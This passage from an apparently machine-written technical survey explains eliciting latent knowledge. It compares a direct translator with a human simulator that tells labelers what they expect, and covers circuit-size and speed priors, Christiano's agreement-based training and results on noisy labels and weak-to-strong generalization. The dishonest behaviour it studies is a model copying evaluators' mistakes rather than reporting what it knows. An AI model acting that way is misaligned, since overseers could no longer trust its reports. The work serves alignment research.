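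One possible repair is to penalize E for all the computation behind whatever it reads, including the part F did. Before F can predict that an adversary will write "there is a cat in the room," it generally has to work out that there is a cat, so E would get a smaller penalty by reading the earlier fact. But this also rewards E for ignoring F's work and redoing the whole prediction in a faster way. Christiano's most basic doubt was about keeping the question answerer separate from a model of humans. The two have a lot in common, and training will tend to find ways for them to share parameters. He expected a method that forbids sharing to be unstable because it works against that pressure. He thought that probably nothing along these lines would work, but also that the speed penalty was "doing something."

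### Reusing the predictor's inference

Christiano and colleagues examined in more detail whether limiting computation would favor the translator in their diamond vault example. It seems at first that it would, because the simulator has to do inference in the human's entire Bayes net to answer even one question.

The honest translator's advantage in computation can vanish as the AI improves. If the AI's net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question may require looking at a great many of them, while simulating a person takes the same amount of computation as before. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The AI tracks every cell, but its human users see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that drift across the grid. To report whether an object is at some location, the translator has to compare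 the cells there with the object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The example assumes that the work of simulating people grows more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, simulating people takes less computation than translating.

Their answer is that there is always more inference to do. A person with more time to study the footage reaches better conclusions, and a simulator trying to match a person's best judgment keeps improving with more computation. The translator can skip much of that work because the AI has already done inference in its own, larger net to predict the video. As the AI grows, the translator can reuse more of the AI's work.

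Hubinger later called this argument "very fragile," and Christiano and colleagues identify its weak point themselves. The argument depends on the training questions being hard enough that a simulator with limited computation gets some of them wrong. If people can work out the training answers exactly with a modest amount of computation, the simulator needs only a fixed amount, and the translator's head start gives it no advantage. Making questions harder doesn't necessarily help. For example, neither people nor the AI can read an encrypted message without the key, so both designs fail on questions about its contents. The method needs questions that take a lot of computation to answer by studying the footage but little to answer by consulting what the AI has already worked out. Translation must also be a better use of extra gates than any other improvement to the simulator. Christiano and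 colleagues considered this approach more hopeful than their earlier ideas and couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would make it work.

Another proposal is to penalize a question answerer for using later parts of the AI's computation. When a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, the translator can answer as soon as the AI has predicted the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the predicted video, in case the screen rips and people notice. But the order can reverse when the robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out, because the AI then predicts what people will believe before it predicts the theft. A model that answers as soon as either prediction is ready can answer before the translator, and it wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

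Hubinger also doubts that speed is a good guide. A strong enough preference for speed selects a table of memorized answers, so simplicity must count too. But then the translator may lose because it takes so long to describe. According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, the human simulator could win unless someone balances speed and simplicity very carefully. Minimizing circuit size avoids having to choose a balance, because a large table takes many gates, but nobody has shown that the balance it strikes is the right one.

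A fast model may also leave out whatever training doesn't test. In Hubinger's example, balls bounce around in a box, and each ball collides only with its neighbors during training. The shortest description of the physics covers collisions between any two balls, but the fastest program checks only neighboring pairs, so it fails once the balls mix.

There is also some evidence from double descent, a pattern seen in real networks. As networks get bigger, their errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak around the size at which a network can just fit its training data, then fall again. The smallest network that fits the data would be near that peak. Hubinger acknowledged that this counts against penalizing total size but not against penalizing depth alone, since networks with very different ratios of depth to width perform about equally well.

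### The circuit distillation prior

Hubinger and Kate Woolverton proposed a way to increase the translator's advantage over the human simulator. They built on another idea from Christiano and colleagues, that a translator works only with the particular predictor it translates, while a human simulator works with almost any predictor. A translator is therefore evidence about its predictor, much as a dictionary is evidence about the language it covers.

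Let M be the predictor, x its input, q a question and a the recorded answer. A question answerer f takes M, x and q and returns an answer. The direct translator is f+ and the human simulator is f−. Write c for the number of gates in a circuit, and p for a prior that gives a circuit of that size a probability of 2⁻ᶜ. Let M′ stand for a predictor drawn at random from this prior. Their circuit distillation prior, p*, is then:

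p*(f) = p(f) × [f fits the answers using M] × [f is consistent] × p(M′ = M | f fits the answers using M′)

Each square bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise. Consistency means that answers about different inputs don't contradict each other, so a model can't report tampering in one scene and deny it in a nearly identical scene where it is harder to see. Hubinger and Woolverton doubt that this check achieves much by itself, because a simulator could imitate people on questions they can answer and make up a consistent story for the rest. Hubinger and Woolverton count the machinery for that story as part of f−. The proposal also requires every recorded answer to be right, since a single wrong label would set the translator's first bracket to zero.

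The last factor is new. It asks how likely someone would be to arrive at M if all they knew was that f answers correctly when attached to it. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm turns the product into a cost in gates, which they approximate as:

c*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − (size of the smallest M′ with which f still fits the answers)

The translator does almost none of the work of finding answers, so everything it looks up has to be there already, in the right form. The smallest predictor it works with is therefore roughly M itself, and its total cost is c(f+). The simulator needs only the part of the predictor that models the human, called H. Its total cost is c(f−) + c(M) − c(H). Writing M−H for the rest of the predictor, the translator wins if

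c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H)

Under a plain preference for small circuits, the translator would have to satisfy c(f+) < c(f−). Now it can exceed that limit by up to the size of the non-human part of the predictor.

A simulator might recover the allowance by working only with certain predictors. It could contain a copy of some of M's gates and output nonsense unless the predictor's gates match. This trick defeats Christiano and colleagues' version of the idea. Under the distillation prior it gains nothing, because each gate the simulator checks adds one gate to its own size and raises the size of the smallest acceptable predictor by only one, and the checking machinery makes the simulator larger still. Checking only the predictor's size doesn't help either, because there are 2 to the power c(M) circuits of that size and the size hardly singles out M.

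A more dangerous simulator would contain a recognizer, a circuit R that identifies M−H with far fewer gates than M−H has. Hubinger and Woolverton think such a recognizer would be hard to build. Their predictor comes from training that favors short descriptions, so R can't have a shorter description than M−H. If it did, "the smallest predictor that R accepts" would be a shorter description of the predictor than the one training found. They couldn't rule out a recognizer that has few gates but a long description, and in that case the condition becomes c(f+) < c(f−) + c(R).

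The table gives the largest translator that would win, using sizes invented for illustration. The predictor has 1,000 million gates, 200 million of which model the human. The simulator has 300 million gates and the recognizer has 150 million.

| What selects the model | Condition for the translator to win | Size limit for the translator (million gates) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size alone | c(f+) < c(f−) | 300 |
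| Distillation prior | c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H) | 1,100 |
| Distillation prior, simulator with a recognizer | c(f+) < c(f−) + c(R) | 450 |

Hubinger and Woolverton claim to improve on plain circuit size in every case they considered, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. The allowance can't exceed the size of the predictor, but there is no limit on how many gates a translation might take. Their condition is hard to meet when translating takes more gates than predicting. It is equivalent to c(f+) − c(M) < c(f−) − c(H), so in the example the translator has to be less than 100 million gates larger than the predictor to beat the simulator.

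## The case that the errors can be kept out of training

Hubinger and Woolverton's distillation prior rejects the direct translator after a single wrong label, so it works only if the training data has no labeling errors. Christiano had tried to deal with such errors in a 2021 proposal for training a translator. Step 1 removes the human simulator's advantage in simplicity, Step 2 gives the translator a small advantage, and Step 3 is meant to make the labels good enough to preserve that advantage. He described the proposal as unfinished and thought the details were unlikely to hold up.

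### Two heads that must agree

In Step 1, a single world model feeds two answer heads, the final parts of the network that turn the world model's contents into answers. One head translates those contents, and the other predicts what a labeler would say. The developers collect questions that they believe people answered correctly, so the two heads should agree on all of them. Building the model then takes two stages. The first stage randomly draws both heads and half of the world model, which contains no facts about how people answer questions. The second stage randomly draws the other half, which includes those facts, and redraws it until the heads agree on every collected question.

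A model of people already contains their language, so a separate description of language is redundant, which puts the translator at a disadvantage. The two-stage procedure describes the language first, then uses that description to narrow down which people the model could represent. If a draw produces people who call chairs "tables", the simulating head outputs "table" and the translating head outputs "chair", so the procedure discards the draw.

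Christiano counted the cost with the invented figures from before: N bits for the world model, 10,000 for the translating head and 1,000 for the simulating head. The first stage costs N/2 + 11,000 bits. Without the agreement condition, the second stage would cost another N/2, and the total of N + 11,000 would be worse than either head alone. But the condition eliminates almost every draw. Suppose a random set of people uses language correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the same as a random translating head. Conditioning on agreement then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

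(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which equals the cost of a plain simulator. One commenter thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads. Christiano replied that the simulating head's 1,000 bits describe how to look up a person's answer, which has no bearing on how rarely random people answer correctly.

The reduction in complexity is smaller if random worlds tend to produce competent speakers. It also can't exceed the complexity of the translating head, because the procedure could always satisfy the condition by making the two heads identical. So Step 1 can at best produce a tie.

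Hubinger tested this step in a follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which assumes that the model fits every label and that every label is correct. He found several ways for a rival model to win. The agreement condition only requires two outputs to match, so a model can use those outputs to check anything, and only the description of the check adds to the model's length. A rival could, for example, require its world model to predict one part of each training input from another part. This requirement may already determine most of the world model, including how people talk, so also requiring the heads to agree would shorten the model's description very little.

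Checking agreement on every possible input, instead of only on the training data, blocks this attack. But people don't understand every possible input, so the check has to exempt questions the modeled person couldn't be expected to understand. The procedure can then draw a person who understands nothing, which exempts every question and removes the saving. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to that version. He suggested checking only basic facts about the world, if someone can define them without referring to a model of a person. He also had no satisfactory answer to the simpler problem that dividing the world model between the two stages may itself take bits to describe.

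### A second, more careful labeler

Step 2 uses a simple and a careful way of labeling. In the simple one, a person answers questions about what is happening around them. In the careful one, people gather camera footage, computer records and many witnesses' answers, get help from AI systems, and work out the best answer they can. People can also label imagined scenes that a model generates.

The developers build a small dataset on which they believe the simple labels are correct. They then make a larger dataset by adding cases in which the careful process found a mistake by the simple labeler, perhaps 10% as many. The two heads must agree on the small dataset, and the head that gives the answers must also fit the large one. This rules out a model that answers by predicting the simple labeler.

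It doesn't rule out a model that predicts the careful labeler. Christiano saw that adding well-labeled examples of blackmail would run into this problem, because the model can learn whatever process produced the labels, and developers can't produce examples on which their own best process fails. He therefore relied on description length. He supposed that the careful labeler takes 2,000 bits to specify and the simple one takes 1,000, and compared the possible pairs of heads.

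| Head that gives the answers | Head it must agree with | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simple labeler | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Translator | Careful labeler | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Careful labeler | Translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Careful labeler | Careful labeler | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
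| Careful labeler | Simple labeler | At least 2,000 | Less than 1,000, by assumption | More than N + 1,000 |

The hoped-for pair, in the top row, wins by 1,000 bits over the pairs with a definite total in which the answering head models the careful labeler. The last row depends on agreement between the two labelers being unsurprising, so that requiring it saves few bits. The careful labeler must also be harder to describe than the simple one. Christiano expected this mainly because the careful process uses AI systems as large as the model. The model can't easily simulate those, so it would have to do something more complicated, such as working out the result of a game between several copies of itself. He worried that a fast simulation of the simple labeler might need similar tricks, and he called the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

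Even if they all hold, a lead of 1,000 bits doesn't last long. Suppose the careful labeler makes predictable mistakes on one yes-or-no question in a thousand. A translator with the best fixed hedge loses about 0.011 bits per question, so its lead is gone after about 88,000 questions. About 88 of those have wrong labels.

The small dataset has to be just as clean. A commenter suggested counting a simple label as correct if the careful process judged it essentially right, but Christiano thought the label had to match the careful process's answer exactly. If slightly wrong labels stay in the dataset, a head that simulates the labeler reproduces them and a translator doesn't, so the simulator regains its advantage.

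### Training only on confident comparisons

Christiano uses a hidden chair to show how a mistake can get past both kinds of labeling. The labeler misses the chair at a glance. Others then study the video, miss it too, and conclude that the original label was right. The wrong count goes into the small dataset as a verified answer.

The goal of Step 3 is labels with no errors that the model can identify, since nobody can produce perfect labels. An error the model can't identify doesn't favor the simulator. Christiano's main suggestion was that developers stop training on answers people write and instead ask the model for two answers, using the pair only when they are confident that one is better. If the model answers "two chairs" and "three chairs" and nobody is sure which is better, the pair has no effect on training. The comparisons do harm only when people confidently reject a good answer.

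Letting people decline to judge helps only if they are less confident when they are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rooms contain a chair that labelers miss, so 5% of the written labels would be wrong. If people decline to judge 45 of those rooms and 450 of the other 950, then 505 comparisons remain and 5 of them are wrong, which is about 1%. If they declined half of each group, the error rate would still be 5%. The hidden chair is a difficult case because people who have studied the video and found nothing are likely to be confident.

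For such cases, Christiano hoped to use the model's own knowledge. A model that understands why people missed the chair could explain the mistake, perhaps by pointing out a chair leg visible in a mirror. People would only have to find the explanation plausible enough to withdraw their judgment, even if they didn't accept it. This training would neither penalize nor reward a model for inventing plausible explanations, so Christiano relied on the first two steps to favor the honest model.

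He also suggested not collecting data when strong adversaries are trying to mislead people. This precaution isn't circular, because a model that has to work today depends only on data collected before today. He described the remaining work on reducing errors as hopes rather than algorithms.

In the discussion of *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano repeated that he would ask people whether one answer is "much wronger" than another. For open-ended questions, he suggested a debate over which answer is better, with the translating head answering closed questions about the facts. A commenter had no objection to the softer training but thought the debate would only move much of the problem, from a choice between answering honestly and predicting human answers to a choice between judging honestly and predicting human judgments. The commenter added that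 people can be highly confident about how many chairs are in a room, but not about how best to design one. A dataset containing only questions that people can answer with high confidence may not be rich enough to teach the translator which true things to mention in an open-ended answer, and the 10,000-bit saving in Step 1 assumed a rich dataset.

### What labels alone can't distinguish

Suppose a video shows a shadow beside a sofa, and a labeler counting the chairs in the room writes "two." In one possible world, the sofa casts the shadow and the label is right. In another, a third chair behind the sofa casts it and the label is wrong. The labeler is equally likely to write "two" in both worlds, so the label provides no evidence about which one is real, and a million such labels provide none either. A training procedure that receives only these videos and labels gets the same data in both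 worlds, so it produces the same model, which gives the wrong answer in one of them.

Other evidence can distinguish the two worlds. Someone could move the sofa, or the model could learn what such shadows mean by predicting later video in which somebody else moves it. A model that has learned this from video can detect the chair, but the labels still reward it for answering "two".

Statisticians have developed corrections for wrong labels, and these depend on having such outside information. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied yes-or-no questions on which each label flips independently, with a probability that depends only on the true answer. Let m be the share of true "yes" cases that labelers record as "no", and f the share of true "no" cases that they record as "yes". Both rates are known, and they add up to less than one. If ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no)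 are the model's losses when the answer is "yes" and "no", the corrected losses are:

- for a recorded "yes": [(1 − f) ℓ(yes) − m ℓ(no)] / (1 − m − f)
- for a recorded "no": [(1 − m) ℓ(no) − f ℓ(yes)] / (1 − m − f)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true answer. In the earlier blackmail example, labelers missed 30% of cases and never reported blackmail that wasn't happening, so m is 0.3 and f is 0. A recorded "no" keeps its ordinary loss, and a recorded "yes" has the loss [ℓ(yes) − 0.3 ℓ(no)] / 0.7. If blackmail is really happening, the average loss is 0.7 × [ℓ(yes) − 0.3 ℓ(no)] / 0.7 + 0.3 ℓ(no) = ℓ(yes). The labelers recorded "yes" for 42% of the footage, and the model with the lowest corrected log loss gives blackmail a probability of 0.42/0.7, or 60%, which is the true rate.

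Natarajan and colleagues show that changing the weights of the two labels also works. With these rates, the model's errors on a recorded "yes" get a weight of 0.65 and its errors on a recorded "no" get 0.35. The model then answers "blackmail" whenever labelers would give that answer more than 35% of the time. On one artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate even after the researchers corrupted 40% of the labels.

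The correction fails when the error rate depends on the input. Suppose the 30% of blackmail cases that labelers miss all happen off camera, so they write "blackmail" for every case on camera and for none off camera. Dividing by 0.7 turns the on-camera 100% into 143%, which isn't a probability, and leaves the off-camera 0% at zero, so the model still answers that no blackmail happened off camera. Using a separate error rate for off-camera threats doesn't help, because m is 1 and f is 0 for those cases and the formula divides by zero. As with the shadow and the sofa, the labels are the same whatever the truth is, so they contain no information to recover.

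If labelers caught even one hidden threat in ten, m would be 0.9 and the correction would work, though the bound on the error from limited data would contain a term ten times as large as with perfect labels. The developers would also have to know the rate for that kind of threat. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) describes a case where the error rates were known. In deep mutational scanning, a type of biology experiment, earlier experiments had established the rates, and the errors didn't depend on the other features of each example. The paper notes that elsewhere the rates may be unknown, or the errors may depend on those features.

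According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), most methods at the time needed known error rates, and estimating those rates required clean labels, repeated labels or further assumptions. Its own method trains without known rates, but *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* limits what any such method can do, as described earlier, even when the errors don't depend on the input. Other researchers estimate the rates from the noisy labels themselves. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) mentions estimators that use the range of probabilities a trained classifier produces. For example, if the classifier never gives "yes" more than 70%, one might infer that labelers miss 30% of true cases. That inference assumes that some inputs leave no doubt about the truth, since otherwise the labelers may have made no mistakes.

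### When several labelers agree

Asking several people the same question can reveal mistakes even when no one knows the correct answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this approach on patient records to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response was unavailable. Starting from a guess at the true answers, the algorithm estimates how often each observer errs, then uses those error rates to weight the observers' answers and improve the guess. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

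Combining labels works well when the labelers' errors are independent. Three labelers who are each wrong 10% of the time then produce a wrong majority on a yes-or-no question only 2.8% of the time. But the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, states the model's assumption that each rating depends only on who gave it and on the item's true category. The model therefore can't represent errors that labelers share, as when a sofa hides the same chair from all of them.

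In that room, each additional labeler who makes the same mistake increases the model's confidence in it. If the model starts from even odds and each labeler has a 10% error rate, three labelers who all deny that there is a third chair move the odds to 9³, or 729 to 1, against it. With five labelers, the odds are 59,049 to 1.

Dawid and Skene's model can even attribute the errors to the only labeler who is right. Suppose that of 100 rooms, 20 have a third chair in plain view, 20 have one behind the sofa, and 60 have no third chair. Two labelers glance in and report only the chairs they can see, while a third moves the sofa. The model can fit these records perfectly by treating the two quick labelers as always right and the careful one as wrongly reporting a third chair in 20 of the 80 rooms where the other two report none. In fact, each quick labeler misses half of the third chairs. If those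 misses were independent, as the model assumes, the two would disagree in about 20 of the 40 rooms that have a third chair. They never disagree, so the false explanation fits the model better.

Christiano's second step avoids this by deciding in advance which process to trust. That helps with mistakes the careful process catches, but the records don't reveal mistakes that both processes make.

### The guarantee that assumes correct labels

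Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyze when training rewards honest answers. These are graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with special nodes for a model's decisions and rewards. In their example, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers never observe sunshine directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and the reward can depend on sunshine only through what the developers do observe.

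They show that rewarding true answers makes honesty the best policy, even for a model that is sometimes wrong. They describe a soccer referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee earns a reward for each correct one, the best policy is always to follow the linesmen, so the referee's calls are honest even when they are wrong.

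The guarantee depends on an infallible review producing correct labels. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have no such review. They write that a model may still have an incentive to be honest if the evaluator's mistakes are random, but they prove that it has none if the mistakes are learnable. They define a mistake as learnable if the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable true answer, given everything the model observes. Labelers' mistakes about the hidden chair are learnable if they usually miss it. Their mistakes about the blackmail footage are also learnable, even though they get only 18% of it wrong, because their most common answer is "no" while the correct answer is more often "yes".

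When an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. This agrees with the derivation from log loss, although Friedl and colleagues use a simpler reward of one for matching the evaluator and zero otherwise. Their theorem covers a model's answers but not the computation that produces them.

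Removing every mistake from the training data doesn't guarantee honesty either. An evaluator may be right throughout training and wrong elsewhere, like the engineer who checks code in the earlier example. A training procedure that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable models may then produce the simulator. Christiano's first two steps are meant to make training favor some of these models over others, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

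The theorems also assume that a model's answers don't affect the situation its reward depends on. A model that warns Alice about a blackmailer might change what the blackmailer does next, and the theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't cover that case.

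## How much accuracy must be given up before size or speed can favor the truth

Developers can reduce the predictable mistakes in their labels but probably can't remove them all. A preference for small or fast circuits might still favor the direct translator if it outweighs the loss the translator incurs on the remaining mistakes. Whether this can happen depends on how training combines size with fit. Developers could pick the smallest of the models that fit the labels best, pick the smallest model that fits them well enough, or add a penalty for each gate to the loss and pick the model with the lowest total. Nobody has measured how many gates a translator or a simulator needs, so the examples use invented gate counts and are illustrations, not published results.

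### The smallest of the best-fitting models

Suppose labelers make predictable mistakes on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the simulator predicts all of them. The translator answers those questions correctly, so its loss is higher than the simulator's, and being smaller can't help it. Size only decides between models tied for the lowest loss, all of which copy the mistakes. One such model might work through a labeler's reasoning, and another might store the labeler's habits in a table. The translator would be excluded even if labelers predictably got only one rare kind of question wrong.

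Hubinger and Woolverton's circuit distillation prior works this way, so a single wrong label makes it fail. Few datasets have no wrong labels. If labelers err independently on one question in a thousand, the chance that a set of 1,000 questions has no wrong labels is about 37%, and for a set of 10,000 it is less than 1 in 20,000.

This condition is also stricter than minimizing log loss. A translator can minimize log loss by giving typos the right probability, but it can't return a typo nobody could have predicted. Neither can the simulator, unless it has memorized that label.

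### The smallest model that is accurate enough

Developers could instead accept some additional loss in exchange for a smaller circuit. They would pick the smallest of the near-optimal models, meaning those whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the lowest achievable. Or they could require a minimum rate of agreement with the labels and pick the smallest model that meets it. Hubinger's counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* sets a similar threshold for average reward.

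In the example, a translator that always answers truthfully agrees with 95% of the labels, and the other 5% are the labelers' mistakes. If the developers require 97% agreement, they exclude this translator. Any circuit that meets the requirement can disagree with at most 3% of the labels, so it must repeat at least two fifths of the mistakes. Lowering the requirement to 94% would admit the translator.

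Allowing 6% disagreement with the labels also admits every other circuit within that limit. Suppose that 12% of the questions are about footage shot at night, and that labelers answer "no" to half of those. A simulator that answers "no" to all of them still agrees with 94% of the labels, and it doesn't need any gates for processing night footage. If the full simulator has 3 million gates and uses 1.5 million of them for night footage, the reduced one has 1.5 million. That makes it smaller than a translator of 2 million gates, and it still copies every mistake the labelers make about daytime footage. The translator can't make the same cut, because correcting the labelers already makes it disagree with 5% of the labels, which leaves only one more point of permitted disagreement.

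Even if the translator's design wins, the winning circuit probably won't keep all of it. One point of allowed disagreement remains, and a circuit can use it to be smaller by giving up on the rare questions that take the most gates, which may be the ones people most need help with.

The same problem arises if the developers state the requirement as a loss. A translator with the best fixed hedge has 0.286 bits of excess loss, so a tolerance of 0.3 bits admits it. The same tolerance admits a simulator that guesses on three questions in ten, since guessing between "yes" and "no" adds one bit of loss on each of those questions. To choose a tolerance, the developers need to know roughly how often their labelers err, which they can't learn from the labels alone.

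### A price for every gate

The developers could also add a charge for size to the loss, so that training minimizes

loss per question + (price per gate × number of gates)

The translator scores better than the simulator only if the penalty per gate, multiplied by the number of gates the translator saves, exceeds its excess loss. With 0.286 bits of excess loss and a million gates saved, the penalty must exceed 0.286 bits per million gates. If the translator has more gates than the simulator, no size penalty can make it score better.

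Suppose a million gates analyze reflections, and without them the model would have to guess on one question in ten. These gates lower the average loss by at most 0.1 bits, but the same penalty adds 0.286 bits for them, so training removes them. It would do the same to any million gates that helped so little. Whether gates predict a labeler's oversight or find a hidden chair, training keeps them only if they improve the fit to the labels by more than the penalty. In rooms where labelers missed the chair, finding it makes the fit worse.

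A high enough penalty on gates favors a model with no question answerer. Giving "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each takes almost no gates and has a log loss of one bit per question. The table compares this coin flip with a translator of 2 million gates and a simulator of 3 million. It counts only the gates that answer questions, assuming the model needs its world model anyway.

| Price per million gates | Translator's total cost | Simulator's total cost | Coin flip's total cost | Winner |
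|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.486 bits | 0.3 bits | 1 bit | Simulator |
| 0.3 bits | 0.886 bits | 0.9 bits | 1 bit | Translator |
| 0.4 bits | 1.086 bits | 1.2 bits | 1 bit | Coin flip |

The translator has the lowest total loss only when the size penalty is between 0.286 and 0.357 bits per million gates. If the translator had 5 million gates and the simulator 6 million, no penalty would favor the translator. It would still be a million gates smaller, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.286 bits per million gates for it to beat the simulator. But at that penalty, its size alone would add 1.43 bits per question, more than the total loss from flipping a coin.

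A penalty on gates can select the translator only if the simulator is at least 40% larger than the translator when 5% of the labels are wrong. The margin falls to about 9% when 1% of the labels are wrong, and to about 1.2% when 0.1% are. Cleaner labels help a penalty on gates much more than a fixed head start. These margins are minimums because models with only some of their components removed are also candidates.

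A translator that hedges better has less excess loss, but hedging requires more gates. Suppose a translator that predicts exactly which labels will be wrong saves only 100,000 gates instead of a million. Its excess loss is 0.05 bits, but the size penalty would have to exceed 0.5 bits per million gates to favor it, a higher threshold than before.

### Preferences that fade and preferences that last

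Hubinger and Woolverton's prior penalizes each gate by one bit only once, however many questions there are, so a smaller translator's head start is fixed and runs out as the data grow. A translator with a million fewer gates starts a million bits ahead and loses that lead after about 3.5 million questions. Spread over that many questions, the penalty is 0.000000286 bits per gate per question, the smallest at which the translator could win. Spread over 35 million questions, it is a tenth of that, which is too small.

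A penalty on gates that applies to every question doesn't weaken as data accumulates, because the total penalty grows at the same rate as the total loss. It acts like a prior that gets stronger with every label. A limit on size doesn't weaken either. If the developers allow at most 2.5 million gates, no amount of data will produce a simulator with 3 million.

Christiano's claim that enough data always favors the simulator therefore assumes that developers won't keep giving up accuracy to avoid it. If they do, they permanently lose the gains that more data would have brought, and other developers who don't penalize gates will get models that fit the data better. A limit on model size also lasts only while developers keep it, and they often train larger models when they have more data.

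A limit on size also doesn't guarantee that training produces the translator. With a limit of 2.5 million gates and a translator that needs 2 million, training will use the remaining half a million for whatever lowers the loss most. If those are enough to copy half of the labelers' mistakes, the loss falls from 0.286 to 0.169 bits.

### When a student can't represent the mistakes

A limit on which functions a model can compute may favor the truth more than a limit on its gates. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a theorem about such a limit. The paper aims to explain weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker model (the supervisor) and becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

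Let d be the average squared difference between two functions' outputs. The theorem states that

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The student is therefore more accurate than its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

The theorem has four conditions. The answers are numbers, and the loss is the squared difference. The functions the student can choose from form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set contains the truth. The student is the function in the set with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor over all inputs, not just a sample. A linear layer on top of a frozen network meets the convexity condition.

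The theorem's assumptions don't restrict the supervisor, so they don't require that the student be unable to represent the supervisor's errors. But the guarantee's usefulness depends on whether the student can represent them. If the student's set of functions contains the supervisor's function, the student copies it exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student gains nothing. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) make this point about their own extension of the theorem in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*.

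The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. We can treat each function as a point, with d as squared distance. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. Because the set is convex, moving the student a little towards the truth keeps it inside the set, so the move can't bring it closer to the supervisor. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

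Suppose rooms have between one and four chairs in plain view, with each number equally common. Half of the rooms, whatever the number in view, have one more chair behind the sofa. Labelers count only the chairs in view, so their mean squared error is 0.5. The student receives the true total and can answer only with a multiple of it plus a constant, so it can represent the truth but not the habit of overlooking hidden chairs. Its closest fit to the labels is five sixths of the true total. The mean squared difference between its answers and the labels is 0.208, and between its answers and the truth it is 0.292. These add up to exactly 0.5, the labelers' error.

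The student has improved, but it still undercounts by half a chair on average, as the labelers do. It avoids only the part of their error that depends on where the chairs are. If it instead receives separate counts of visible and hidden chairs, it can ignore the hidden count and match every label. Its error then returns to 0.5, so the extra information makes it less accurate.

The model in Christiano's setting is like this better-informed student. It knows where the chairs are and what the labelers will notice, so it can compute the answer the labelers would give. For the theorem to help, someone would have to find a set of functions that includes the translator and excludes every close imitation of the labelers. If the model knew nothing about people, the functions it could compute would form such a set, but a good world model includes people.

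Where the theorem applies, its guarantee doesn't weaken with more data. Charikar and colleagues' second theorem covers a student that learns from a finite sample and can only approximate the truth. It adds error terms, and the ones from the sample shrink as the number of labels grows. More labels bring the student closer to the best fit within its set, but not outside that set.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. When they used a neural network to generate the true answers, the student's gain was about equal to the misfit. They also trained a large chemistry model on labels from eight smaller models, to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fats. The rule implied by the theorem is to choose the student with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit, and that student did have the lowest error. But its error was 1.071, above the theorem's bound of 0.897, so the theorem's conditions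 didn't hold exactly. On another chemistry dataset, the rule didn't pick the best student. When a less capable student learned from a more capable supervisor, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost.

### Which errors a student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact account of the error of students that fit a linear layer by least squares. Such a student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its own error is the inherited part plus whatever part of the truth it can't represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

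They also show that a student's disagreement with its supervisor isn't by itself evidence of improvement. They construct two worlds with identical supervisors' answers and identical resulting students, where only the truth differs. Learning from the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Even unlimited unlabeled data can't distinguish the two worlds without some correct labels. Charikar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the truth is in the student's set.

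*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same one-to-one inheritance in another linear setting. It adds that what the teacher can't represent limits the student, which matches a deficient teacher by discarding information it could have learned. A model does something similar when it learns to answer "two" about a room with three chairs.

Christiano's question answerer gives probabilities and trains on log loss, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's extension covers probabilities and measures misfit by KL divergence, but it reverses the usual training objective. It weights each answer by how likely the student is to give it, whereas ordinary log loss uses the labeler's probability. The extension also requires the supervisor's probabilities to lie strictly between zero and one, while a person usually writes down one answer. *The Capabilities and Limitations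 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends the proof to KL divergence and keeps the convexity condition.

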